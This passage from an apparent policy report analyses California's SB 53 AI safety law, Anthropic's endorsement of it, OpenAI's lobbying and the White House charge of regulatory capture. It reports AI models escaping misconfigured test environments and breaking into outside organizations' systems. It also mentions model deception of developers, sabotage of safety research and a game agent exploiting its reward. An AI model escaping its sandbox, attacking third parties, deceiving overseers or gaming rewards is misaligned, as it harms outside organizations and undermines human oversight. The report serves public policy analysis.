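Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy. The new version, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

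When a large developer materially modifies its framework, SB 53 requires only that it publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer doesn't need anyone's permission, and the act sets no standard for the justification. A developer may therefore weaken its framework as much as it likes, provided that the new version still covers the required topics and the developer explains the change.

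Even this modest rule probably did not apply to the February rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic had designated a different document as its framework. A lawyer could argue that the rule did apply, because the act defines a framework by its function, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for handling catastrophic risks, which fairly describes the policy. The argument is untested, and winning it would achieve little because Anthropic had already published the new policy.

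The ban on false statements is broader than the framework rule because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document. If Anthropic had kept the pledge on its website while secretly deciding to ignore it, the attorney general might have had a case. The law therefore gives some protection against a developer secretly abandoning even a voluntary promise, but it does not stop the developer from abandoning that promise openly.

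A common criticism of SB 53 is that it only codifies what companies already do. Wiener's own office said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". Anthropic replied in its December post that the law ensures companies can't quietly abandon their commitments once models become more capable or competition intensifies.

The February rewrite is a good test of that reply, because a pledge to pause is the kind of promise competition would be expected to erode. The reply holds if read literally, since Anthropic abandoned the pledge in public. But SB 53 deserves little credit for that, because the Responsible Scaling Policy had been public since 2023, and journalists and critics would have noticed the change without any law.

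Anthropic argued in its endorsement that without SB 53, competition could push labs to cut back their safety programs. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic weakened a central safety promise, apparently because of its competitors, and the law did nothing to stop it. At most, SB 53 discourages companies from weakening safety commitments in ways they would be ashamed to announce. That could matter for a developer that discloses little, but it matters less for Anthropic, which publishes a lot anyway.

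SB 53 punishes companies for breaking their promises, but Anthropic could still decide which promises to put in the binding document and could later rewrite them. This makes its endorsement weaker evidence that it was willing to be bound.

### The first alleged violation

The law had been in force for about five weeks when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety framework calls for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without them.

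OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently over long periods, an ability it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. But it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and had used the model's safety report to clarify it. OpenAI also said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and expert judgment. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous.

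The duty to follow the framework is loose if a developer can decide what its own rule means on the day it releases a model. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Still, the law meant that OpenAI had to defend its reading of the framework as a legal position. Before 2026, it could have treated the complaint as a public relations problem.

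The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, but over cyberattacks its AI agents carried out, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

The Midas Project could bring its complaint because it treated OpenAI's main safety policy as the legally binding one. Anyone making a similar complaint about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would first have to address the company's statement that the policy is voluntary.

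### The July 2026 incidents

Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026, that its models had escaped their testing environments and broken into the computer systems of three organizations, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* recounts. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the evaluations were misconfigured and dated back to April, and that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. OpenAI had disclosed a similar event shortly before, in which its models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

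The state said that the OpenAI attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Mission Local reported that the law did not cover the Anthropic breaches either. Most people would probably call both the attack and the breaches safety incidents.

The text mostly supports that conclusion. There are no reports of deaths, injuries or stolen Anthropic model weights in these incidents, which rules out the first and third categories. The second requires actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and nothing reported about the breaches comes close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

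The fourth category, deception of the developer, is harder to rule out. The act excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception aimed at the developer's controls, and a test of hacking skill isn't obviously designed to elicit that. KQED reads the exclusion more broadly, as expressly covering the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. Wiener's office had given the example of a developer that catches a model lying about its safety controls "during routine testing", and said the developer would have to report the lie if it materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

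Anthropic's breaches probably fail a different part of the definition, because a model that breaks into an outside organization through a misconfigured test hasn't necessarily deceived Anthropic. The state would also have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. So the incidents were probably not reportable, although the fact that they happened during tests doesn't by itself determine whether they were.

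It is unclear whether the bill would have covered them before the September 2025 amendments. Those amendments limited some incident categories to events that cause actual harm, but the committee's summary doesn't identify which ones.

Anthropic therefore seems to have disclosed the breaches voluntarily. That is to its credit, though it did so only days after OpenAI's disclosure, when silence had become riskier. Anthropic might still be fined under SB 53, because the law allows fines for developers that fail to follow their own frameworks, even if no reportable incident occurs. Anthropic's compliance framework covers loss of control and the response to safety incidents, but the attorney general would have to show that the company broke a specific promise in it.

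Even a reportable incident might have stayed out of public view. CalMatters (2025) explained that incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and that companies' trade secrets may be redacted when the state shares the reports with legislators and the governor. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymized totals. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether companies have reported no incidents or several.

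This is a serious weakness in a law whose main purpose is to inform the government. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with twelve co-authors, defends SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks before legislators commit to stricter rules. On that view, light duties are acceptable at first because the information they produce will improve later laws. But the breaches of 2026 were just the sort of evidence that legislators needed, and they learned of them from the companies' voluntary announcements. The report itself says that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. (One of its authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead Newsom's working group and has since joined Anthropic.)

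### Proposals to restore what legislators removed

OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. On September 18, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks on safety frameworks and a duty to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He had already signed two laws that year to register outside evaluators and set standards for them, but neither law requires a company to hire an evaluator.

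The recommendations Newsom released in November would undo several of the cuts made in September 2025. CalMatters reported that the recommendations would make independent audits mandatory, widen incident reporting, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. They would also let state officials order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous system if its developer refused to act. Companies would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours, a shorter deadline than even SB 1047 set.

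## Anthropic's endorsement and the opposition of other firms in 2025

While SB 53 was moving through the California legislature, Congress considered blocking enforcement of state laws like it. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to attach a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws to the 2025 federal budget bill, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) counted 1,071 AI-related bills across all 50 states at the time. Congress dropped the moratorium before the budget bill passed the Senate, but MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) described the idea as "back in play" by September.

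Dario Amodei had opposed the moratorium in a June opinion piece for the New York Times. He argued that ten years was far too long to freeze state action on such a fast-changing technology, and he proposed a federal transparency standard instead. The other frontier companies supported preemption, according to the LessWrong post *AI companies policy advocacy*. That doesn't prove that each of them favored Cruz's version, which would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

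In one respect, opposing the moratorium was riskier for Anthropic than endorsing SB 53. The bill had specific terms that the company had decided it could accept, whereas opposing the moratorium left it exposed to any law a state might pass over the next ten years, including laws it would strongly dislike. A firm that cared only about its own costs would have had a good reason to keep quiet. Still, Anthropic's stand is only modest evidence of conviction, because an opinion piece takes little effort to write and the company did want federal rules eventually.

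### Was the outcome still open?

The votes and dates below come from LegiScan. The table adds Anthropic's endorsement and Newsom's first public hint that he would sign.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 29 | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves the bill, 11 to 1 |
| September 5 | Assembly amends it on the floor |
| September 8 | Anthropic endorses it |
| September 11 | Assembly privacy committee approves the new text, 12 to 1 |
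| September 12 | Assembly passes it, 59 to 7 |
| September 13 | Senate agrees to the changes, 29 to 8 |
| September 23 | The bill reaches Newsom |
| September 24 | Newsom hints that he will sign |
| September 29 | Newsom signs |

By the time Anthropic endorsed the bill, the legislature was unlikely to reject it. Only one committee member had voted no on August 29, although Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) had said that vote could defeat Wiener's effort for a second year.

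Newsom's decision was harder to predict. In Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published shortly before the endorsement, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and a critic of SB 1047, put the chance that SB 53 would become law by the end of September at roughly 75%. Newsom had until mid-October to decide, so some of the remaining 25% covered a late signature rather than a veto. In its favor, the bill drew on a report that Newsom had commissioned, but Jim Steyer, the founder of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that Newsom "needs money from the tech industry". Ten days after the endorsement, Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Weighs Novel AI Bills vs. Tech Economy* (2025) still called the decision a dilemma.

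People inside the negotiations probably knew more than the press did. At the September 11 hearing, Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told legislators that the last round of amendments came out of talks with the governor's administration and other stakeholders, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). A governor is unlikely to veto a bill whose wording his staff helped settle.

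Anthropic also had some part in drafting the law. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press, for its article *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, that the company gave "technical assistance" before it publicly supported the law. He also acknowledged that Wiener had talked with the trade group TechNet, but Wiener's office would not say who had asked for which change. So Anthropic may have had reason on September 8 to think the odds were better than 75%.

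On September 24, at an event with Bill Clinton, Newsom said that a bill on his desk struck "the right balance" and added, "We worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry." Bloomberg Government's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025) noted that he hadn't said which bill he meant, but Russell, in the Sacramento Bee, took the remark as a promise to sign Wiener's bill. A major developer's support made it easier for Newsom to claim that he had worked with industry.

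Anthropic passes the timing test because it publicly endorsed SB 53 before the final legislative votes and the governor's decision, though the bill was already likely to become law.

### Anthropic's argument

The case that Anthropic made for the bill has four premises.

1. Federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state rules, but powerful AI will not wait for Washington to agree on them.
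2. Without a law, competition will increasingly tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs.
3. A legal duty to disclose removes that temptation, because every large developer is under the same duty.
4. The law can exempt startups and smaller companies from unnecessary burdens, because they are less likely to build powerful models.

Events have largely supported the pessimism about federal action. Wiener told the September hearing that Congress had never passed even a basic data privacy law. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI laws, a step away from a federal safety standard.

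The claim about competition also has decent support. Newsom's working group had concluded that competitive pressure was undermining safety, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. But Amodei's own remarks are a little at odds with the claim. He told KQED on the day of the endorsement that Anthropic had managed to do its safety testing "while being a profitable and fast-growing company", so other large companies could do it too. If companies can grow that easily while doing safety work, the temptation to cut back on it can't be very strong. Both claims can be true if the pressure is mild now and will get worse, as Anthropic's phrase "growing incentives" suggests.

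The third premise is true only of disclosure, since the law sets no standard for the safeguards themselves.

The exemption for small companies fits poorly with the rest of the argument. If rivalry pushes developers to cut corners, a startup with a powerful model and almost no disclosure duties would add to that pressure. The working group had cautioned against thresholds based on company size. Amodei gave KQED a more political reason for the exemption: "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition."

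### The three things Anthropic wanted added

Anthropic also said that regulation should go further than SB 53 in three ways. It worried that the computing threshold of 10^26 FLOP might miss some powerful models. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests, evaluations and safeguards. It also thought regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changed.

All three requests concern provisions that legislators had just narrowed, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the September 11 hearing. Anthropic complained about the cuts within days, which suggests that it had not wanted every cut.

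Anthropic did not ask legislators to bring back independent audits, the $10 million penalty or protection for contractors who report dangers. Removing these provisions reduced developers' exposure to outside checks and punishment more than any other cuts did.

The requests also came too late to affect the bill much, because the legislature had to finish by that Friday. Anthropic left them out of its letter to the committee, as the analysis quotes it, and wrote only that no major piece of legislation is perfect. A supporter trying to pass a bill in its last week has a good reason not to reopen the text, so the omission isn't evidence of bad faith, but it does mean that Anthropic gave up nothing by making the requests publicly.

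### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

On August 11, four weeks before Anthropic's endorsement, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom with a quite different request (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). The letter never mentions SB 53, but it concerns state rules for frontier models, and SB 53 was the main bill of that kind in California.

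Lehane proposed that the state treat a developer as compliant with its rules if the developer had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice, or entered a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Code of Practice is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CAISI evaluates models for risks to national security.

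Lehane argued that duplicate rules waste effort and that federal evaluators can run tests that need sensitive information, which a state can't do. He said Chinese developers were unlikely to obey US state laws, so inconsistent rules would only slow down their American competitors. He also warned against a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to the California environmental law that OpenAI blamed for making housing much harder to build.

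The point about testing is a good one, since California had no agency that could evaluate a frontier model for weapons risks. But testing is a poor substitute for what SB 53 requires, because a CAISI evaluation doesn't oblige a company to publish a safety framework or protect an employee who reports a danger. The EU code requires companies to have a framework but, as Transformer pointed out, not to publish it in full.

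By Lehane's account, OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the EU code and had committed to working with CAISI, so under his proposal California would have counted it as compliant from the start. Companies would have qualified by signing, and the letter includes no provision for a company that later broke or left its agreement. In this report's terms, OpenAI was asking California to accept a voluntary commitment in place of a binding rule, at least for companies that chose the federal route.

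Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, doubted that OpenAI cared much about harmonization. He wrote on X that the company had never set out coherent principles for federal AI regulation, and he suspected that its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". This is a guess about motive, but it fits OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, in which OpenAI backed no federal bill that would have bound it.

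SB 53 ended up with a narrower form of what OpenAI wanted. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents as an alternative way to comply, but according to the committee's analysis, they must be at least as strict as SB 53 and be aimed at catastrophic risk. The EU code and agreements between a company and an agency don't qualify. This is a reasonable compromise because it removes duplication without letting companies swap a stricter rule for a looser one.

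### The trade groups and Meta

OpenAI, Google and Meta are not on the committee's list of supporters and opponents. At the hearing, Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked Wiener why the large platforms weren't taking a position, and he replied, "I can't speak for them."

Their trade groups publicly opposed the bill. The Consumer Technology Association claimed that SB 53 would drive investment and jobs out of California, according to NBC News' *Anthropic backs California bill that would mandate AI transparency measures*. Chamber of Progress worried about innovation and wanted a uniform federal approach, as did OpenAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom risks alienating Big Tech and Agriculture ahead of 2028*. The warning about jobs is weak because, as Wiener told the hearing, the law applies to any company that does business in California, so a developer could not avoid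 it by moving its offices to Texas.

The most detailed objections came from the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, which represents Apple, Amazon and Google. These groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further, although they thanked Wiener for the changes he had already made. Besides their complaints about small developers and fines, they raised four points:

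- The bill should state that a developer isn't responsible for a model that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified.
- Summaries of internal risk assessments every three months were unnecessary, and hackers or foreign adversaries might steal them from the state.
- California's general whistleblower law was already adequate.
- Companies should get at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

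The request about modified models was fair, and it would have mattered most to companies that released their models openly, as Meta did then. The worry about theft was also reasonable. But the 60-day correction period would have made the law largely ineffective, because a company could have skipped a required report and published it only if the state complained.

Transformer reported that the industry, which had campaigned publicly in 2024, was now raising its complaints mostly in private, in Wiener's office. Sunny Gandhi of Encode told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team on how they might be harmed if too many insiders could claim whistleblower protection. In a headline from the week of the rewrite, which KQED linked to, Politico attributed the changes to "apparent input from OpenAI, others".

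Meta's objections are the hardest to identify. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law*, a news report reposted by meetrajeshwar (2025), described the signing as the end of a lobbying battle with companies including OpenAI and Meta. But Meta's clearest public statement on the bill came after Newsom signed it, when a spokesperson told KQED that Meta supported "balanced AI regulation" and that the law was "a positive step in that direction".

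Jack Clark was warmer in his statement that day, saying Anthropic was proud to have worked with Wiener "to help bring industry to the table". He also repeated that federal standards remained essential, so Anthropic and its critics still agreed that the rules should eventually come from the federal government, but disagreed about what to do until then.

The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said in October that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments "for harmonization with other standards". This is accurate in the narrow sense that OpenAI never registered as an opponent. But under the proposal in Lehane's letter, the law would have required very little of OpenAI, which is close to what an opponent would have wanted.

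### The subpoenas

Kwon was responding to a more serious accusation from Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, who wrote on X on October 10 that OpenAI had used legal intimidation against his organization. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) recounts that OpenAI had served Calvin with two subpoenas in early August, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally. The Midas Project, which also supported SB 53, received a similar demand.

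The subpoenas came out of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which Encode had filed a brief backing some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI asked for documents on any role Musk had in founding Encode, and for communications between Encode, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to press reporting quoted in *OpenAI #15*, a blog post by thezvi that is very critical of OpenAI. Calvin said no such documents existed.

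Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project wrote on X that OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organization and former employee his group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). He said he would have answered "man I wish" if the company had just asked whether Musk funded him.

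OpenAI said it wanted to know whether competitors were funding or coordinating its critics. Kwon pointed to Encode's decision to side with Musk and said it was standard practice to have a sheriff's deputy deliver a subpoena.

That explanation is plausible for Encode, which had chosen to take part in the lawsuit. It is less plausible for the request to the Midas Project, because finding out who funds a group doesn't require a list of the journalists it has spoken to. Whatever OpenAI intended, a small non-profit that has to answer a broad legal demand in August has less time to work on a bill up for a vote in September.

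However, the demands described in these accounts concern Musk and the restructuring of OpenAI, and the link to SB 53 rests mostly on who received the subpoenas and when. OpenAI may have been trying to weaken the bill's supporters, or it may have been litigating aggressively while its critics happened to be working on the bill. The letter to Newsom is much better evidence of what OpenAI thought about state regulation.

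### Who wants a level playing field?

Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". Senator Scott Wiener's office promoted the bill with the same phrase. In August, in a post accompanying Lehane's letter, OpenAI (2025) argued against separate state rules on the grounds that consistent federal guidelines would "level the playing field for start-ups". Since both sides used this language, it is little evidence of anyone's motives.

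Anthropic's version of the argument is more specific, but a sincere firm and a strategic one could both make it. A sincere firm that publishes unflattering test results today might worry that it will stop if its rivals stop, and so want a law that binds itself as well as them. A strategic firm might simply resent paying for tests that its rivals skip, and want them to pay too, as the German carmakers did. Since both firms would endorse SB 53 and talk about a level playing field, the argument should hardly change a doubter's estimate of whether Anthropic is sincere.

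A firm that distrusts its own future conduct should want the law to go beyond its current practice, with outside audits and penalties large enough to hurt, whereas a firm that wants its rivals to catch up should want the law to stop near that practice. On this test, Anthropic's record in September 2025 is mixed. It endorsed a bill that required little more than it was already doing, and it didn't ask for the audits to be restored. Its request for more detailed disclosure fits either motive, because it already published a lot. Its request that regulators be able to update the rules is harder to explain as strategy, since a regulator could use that power to impose duties that Anthropic would find expensive.

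The strategic explanation also has a weakness, because OpenAI and Google already published much the same kinds of documents as Anthropic. SB 53 therefore added little to their costs either, so Anthropic had little to gain from having the law apply to them. Meta may have been an exception, as Transformer singled it out as the frontier company that had not signed the EU code. Otherwise, the most likely commercial benefit to Anthropic was to its reputation, and that benefit was larger because no other large developer endorsed the bill.

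## The White House charge of regulatory capture

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, a venture capitalist then serving as President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. If he was right, the endorsement was strategic, and the company could not be expected to back a rule that hurt it.

### The exchange of October 2025

The quarrel began with *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay by Anthropic co-founder and policy lead Jack Clark (2025). Clark compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but with AI, he wrote, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature". He was optimistic about how far the technology would go but also "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors.

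The essay's policy proposals were modest. Clark wanted the public to force AI companies to share data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems, and he didn't mention SB 53. But his critics can point to a passage where he wrote that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", that a crisis would surely come, and that people should have policy ideas ready. Anyone who already suspected Anthropic of using fear for political ends could read that as an admission. A kinder reading is that Clark wanted disclosure rules in place before a crisis so that governments would not overreact to it.

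Sacks replied on X on October 14 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed SB 53 only because Washington had made no progress on a national rule. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help "the entire ecosystem", and compared disclosure to the labels on food and medicine.

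Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, joined the criticism, accusing safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through their influence in California (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic and pointed out that the White House had recently approved its Claude app for government use. He said the company had chosen to present itself as "a foe of the Trump administration".

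Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". His defense did little to answer the charge of regulatory capture. He praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI in the same post, though none of them had endorsed SB 53, and his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in Anthropic. Sacks dismissed him as a funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, then said the real issue was Anthropic's agenda to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. This complaint was separate from regulatory capture and applied poorly to SB 53, which has no rules about the political content of a model's answers.

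Dario Amodei responded on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), which listed the ways Anthropic worked with the administration. The company had a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Defense Department, offered Claude to federal agencies for $1, and had publicly praised Trump's AI Action Plan. He said Anthropic had opposed only one provision of the 2025 budget bill, the moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed 99 to 1.

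Amodei also revealed that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for companies with under $500 million in revenue. 404 Media took him to mean that Anthropic had withheld its support until legislators added the exemption, but he didn't write that. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) concluded that the company was doing damage control without giving up any of its positions.

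### How firms profit from rules that bind them

The idea behind Sacks's charge is usually traced to the economist George Stigler. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued in 1971 that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. (Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.)

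Stigler thought an established industry would usually rather have barriers against new competitors than cash subsidies, because subsidies attract newcomers who then share them. His examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. He also studied the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be stricter in states where rail journeys were short, which is where trucks took the most business from railroads.

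He also observed, less famously, that politics tends to favor small firms within a regulated industry. When the government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8%.

Stigler's famous sentence is too strong, as a retrospective in ProMarket argues. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes the economist Sam Peltzman's later, more careful view that even a rule that makes people safer can reduce competition, because large firms can more easily pay for compliance. Peltzman's examples are drug testing requirements and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms, which led many small banks to close. This is the fairest form of Sacks's worry because it doesn't require the rule to be a sham.

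Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a firm gains from such a rule. They imagine a dominant firm with many small competitors. If the competitors' costs go up, they produce less, and the dominant firm can raise its price or sell more. The rule may raise the dominant firm's own costs too, so it is sure to profit only if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its average cost. In simplified form, the condition is:

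k × (rise in rivals' marginal cost) > rise in own average cost

Here k is the share of the rivals' extra cost that is passed on in the market price. It is 1 if customers buy the same amount at any price, and 0 if they refuse to pay any more. Salop and Scheffman add that higher average costs can drive small firms out or stop new ones from entering, and that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

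Bruce Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) how rules of this kind win public support. Baptists want bars to close on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers want the same law because they sell more when bars are shut. Yandle developed the idea after reviewing federal regulations in the 1970s and finding that some companies feared he would succeed in removing expensive rules.

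The Baptists in this story mean what they say. Amodei and Clark could likewise be sincere about the dangers of AI while Anthropic profits from the rules they favor, so proving their sincerity would not refute the capture charge.

### Testing the charge

Sacks's posts were short and left most of the argument unstated. To work, it needs at least three premises.

1. The rules that Anthropic supports burden start-ups.
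2. Anthropic gains from that burden.
3. Anthropic exaggerates the risks of AI in order to get the rules.

His additional claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation is easy to reject. SB 53 was only one of the 1,071 AI bills that MultiState counted nationwide in 2025, and one company's lobbying cannot explain the 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium.

**Burdens on start-ups.** SB 53's revenue threshold seriously weakens the first premise. A start-up with revenue below $500 million has few duties under the act and faces no fine. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, the act barely raises the start-up's costs, while it raises Anthropic's a little. Anthropic proposed the exemption, which a company that wanted to hurt small rivals would not have done.

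Amodei's other defense is weaker. He wrote that tens of thousands of start-ups use Claude, so damaging them "makes no sense for us". This argument holds for companies that build products on Anthropic's models, but a start-up that trains its own model is a competitor, and Anthropic would lose nothing if it failed.

Sacks's side can reply that legislators may lower the revenue threshold. If compliance cost every covered developer a hypothetical $5 million a year, Anthropic would have spent about 0.07% of its annualized revenue of $7 billion in October 2025. A company at the $500 million threshold would spend 1%. If legislators later cut the threshold to $50 million, companies just above it would spend about 10%, enough to put some of them out of business. Investors may hesitate even before a start-up reaches the threshold, because they value it for what it could become.

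Some of the evidence supports this reply. The act's findings allow for later rules on smaller companies, and Anthropic itself wanted regulators to be able to update the law. But legislators raised the threshold while drafting the bill and kept for themselves the power to change it. That fits Stigler's observation about small firms. Lowering the threshold is possible, but it would take a new political fight in which start-ups would have sympathetic allies.

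A second reply is that companies may face different laws in different states. A start-up that California exempts might still fall under a New York or Texas law with different definitions and deadlines, and even an exempt company has to pay a lawyer to confirm that it is exempt. Anthropic can spread those costs over far more revenue than a start-up can. This is a good argument against a patchwork of state laws, which Anthropic helped keep possible by opposing the moratorium.

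However, the burden that differing state laws place on start-ups is weak evidence of regulatory capture. Anthropic has said repeatedly that it would prefer one federal standard, which would remove the burden it is accused of wanting, and the moratorium offered no such standard. Many of the laws that trouble start-ups, such as Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, regulate how companies use AI and have little to do with SB 53.

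The best argument that Anthropic profits from SB 53 is that a reputation for safety attracts banks, hospitals and government agencies, which want a supplier they can trust. Clark's comparison with product labels supports this argument, since labels help the company whose label looks best. If a law requires every large developer to publish its safety practices, customers can see that Anthropic's are good, and Anthropic benefits without excluding start-ups or anyone else.

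Talk of danger might also help sales. 404 Media, which scorned Clark's essay, noted that many of the industry's critics think such warnings make AI companies look more powerful and valuable.

This reply is strong and probably describes a real benefit, but it isn't what Stigler or Sacks meant by capture. A firm that wins customers because its product is safer and a law makes the difference visible is competing on quality. Customers would be worse off only if the published information misled them or if Anthropic's practices were no better than anyone else's. The reputation argument therefore gives Anthropic a plausible strategic motive but doesn't support Sacks's complaint about start-ups.

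Whether Anthropic exaggerates AI's risks depends partly on whether its leaders believe what they say. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quoted Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator, who agreed that Anthropic's employees were worried but thought the company was hypocritical for building AI anyway.

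Clark's own history is better evidence. He recalled in his essay that he and Amodei published a post in December 2016, while both worked at OpenAI, about an AI system learning to play a boat-racing video game. The system learned to circle and crash into the same targets because this scored more points than finishing the race. Amodei loved the example because it "explains the safety problem". He and Clark were therefore making the same argument about four years before Anthropic existed, when they had no rivals to burden or law to shape.

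Clark may have exaggerated even if he was sincere. Calling a language model a "creature" invites readers to imagine more than the evidence supports, and he conceded that his policy ideas don't depend on whether AI systems are really self-aware. Since then, though, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have broken into outside organizations during tests, which is the sort of unpredictable behavior he was warning about, so the third premise looks weaker now than it did in October 2025.

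Gizmodo reported that Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, said they had sold much of their AI holdings, but that in July 2025 Craft had led or joined a $22 million investment in an AI start-up. The start-up advertised its link to the "White House AI adviser". The investment gives Sacks a reason to dislike rules for AI companies, just as Hoffman had a reason to defend Anthropic, but it doesn't show that Sacks's argument is wrong.

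### "A DMV for AI"

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his post. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, traced the new argument to the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said on the show that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks said that Amodei wanted rules only Anthropic could easily follow. He compared a regulatory agency to the offices that issue driving licenses and said it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval".

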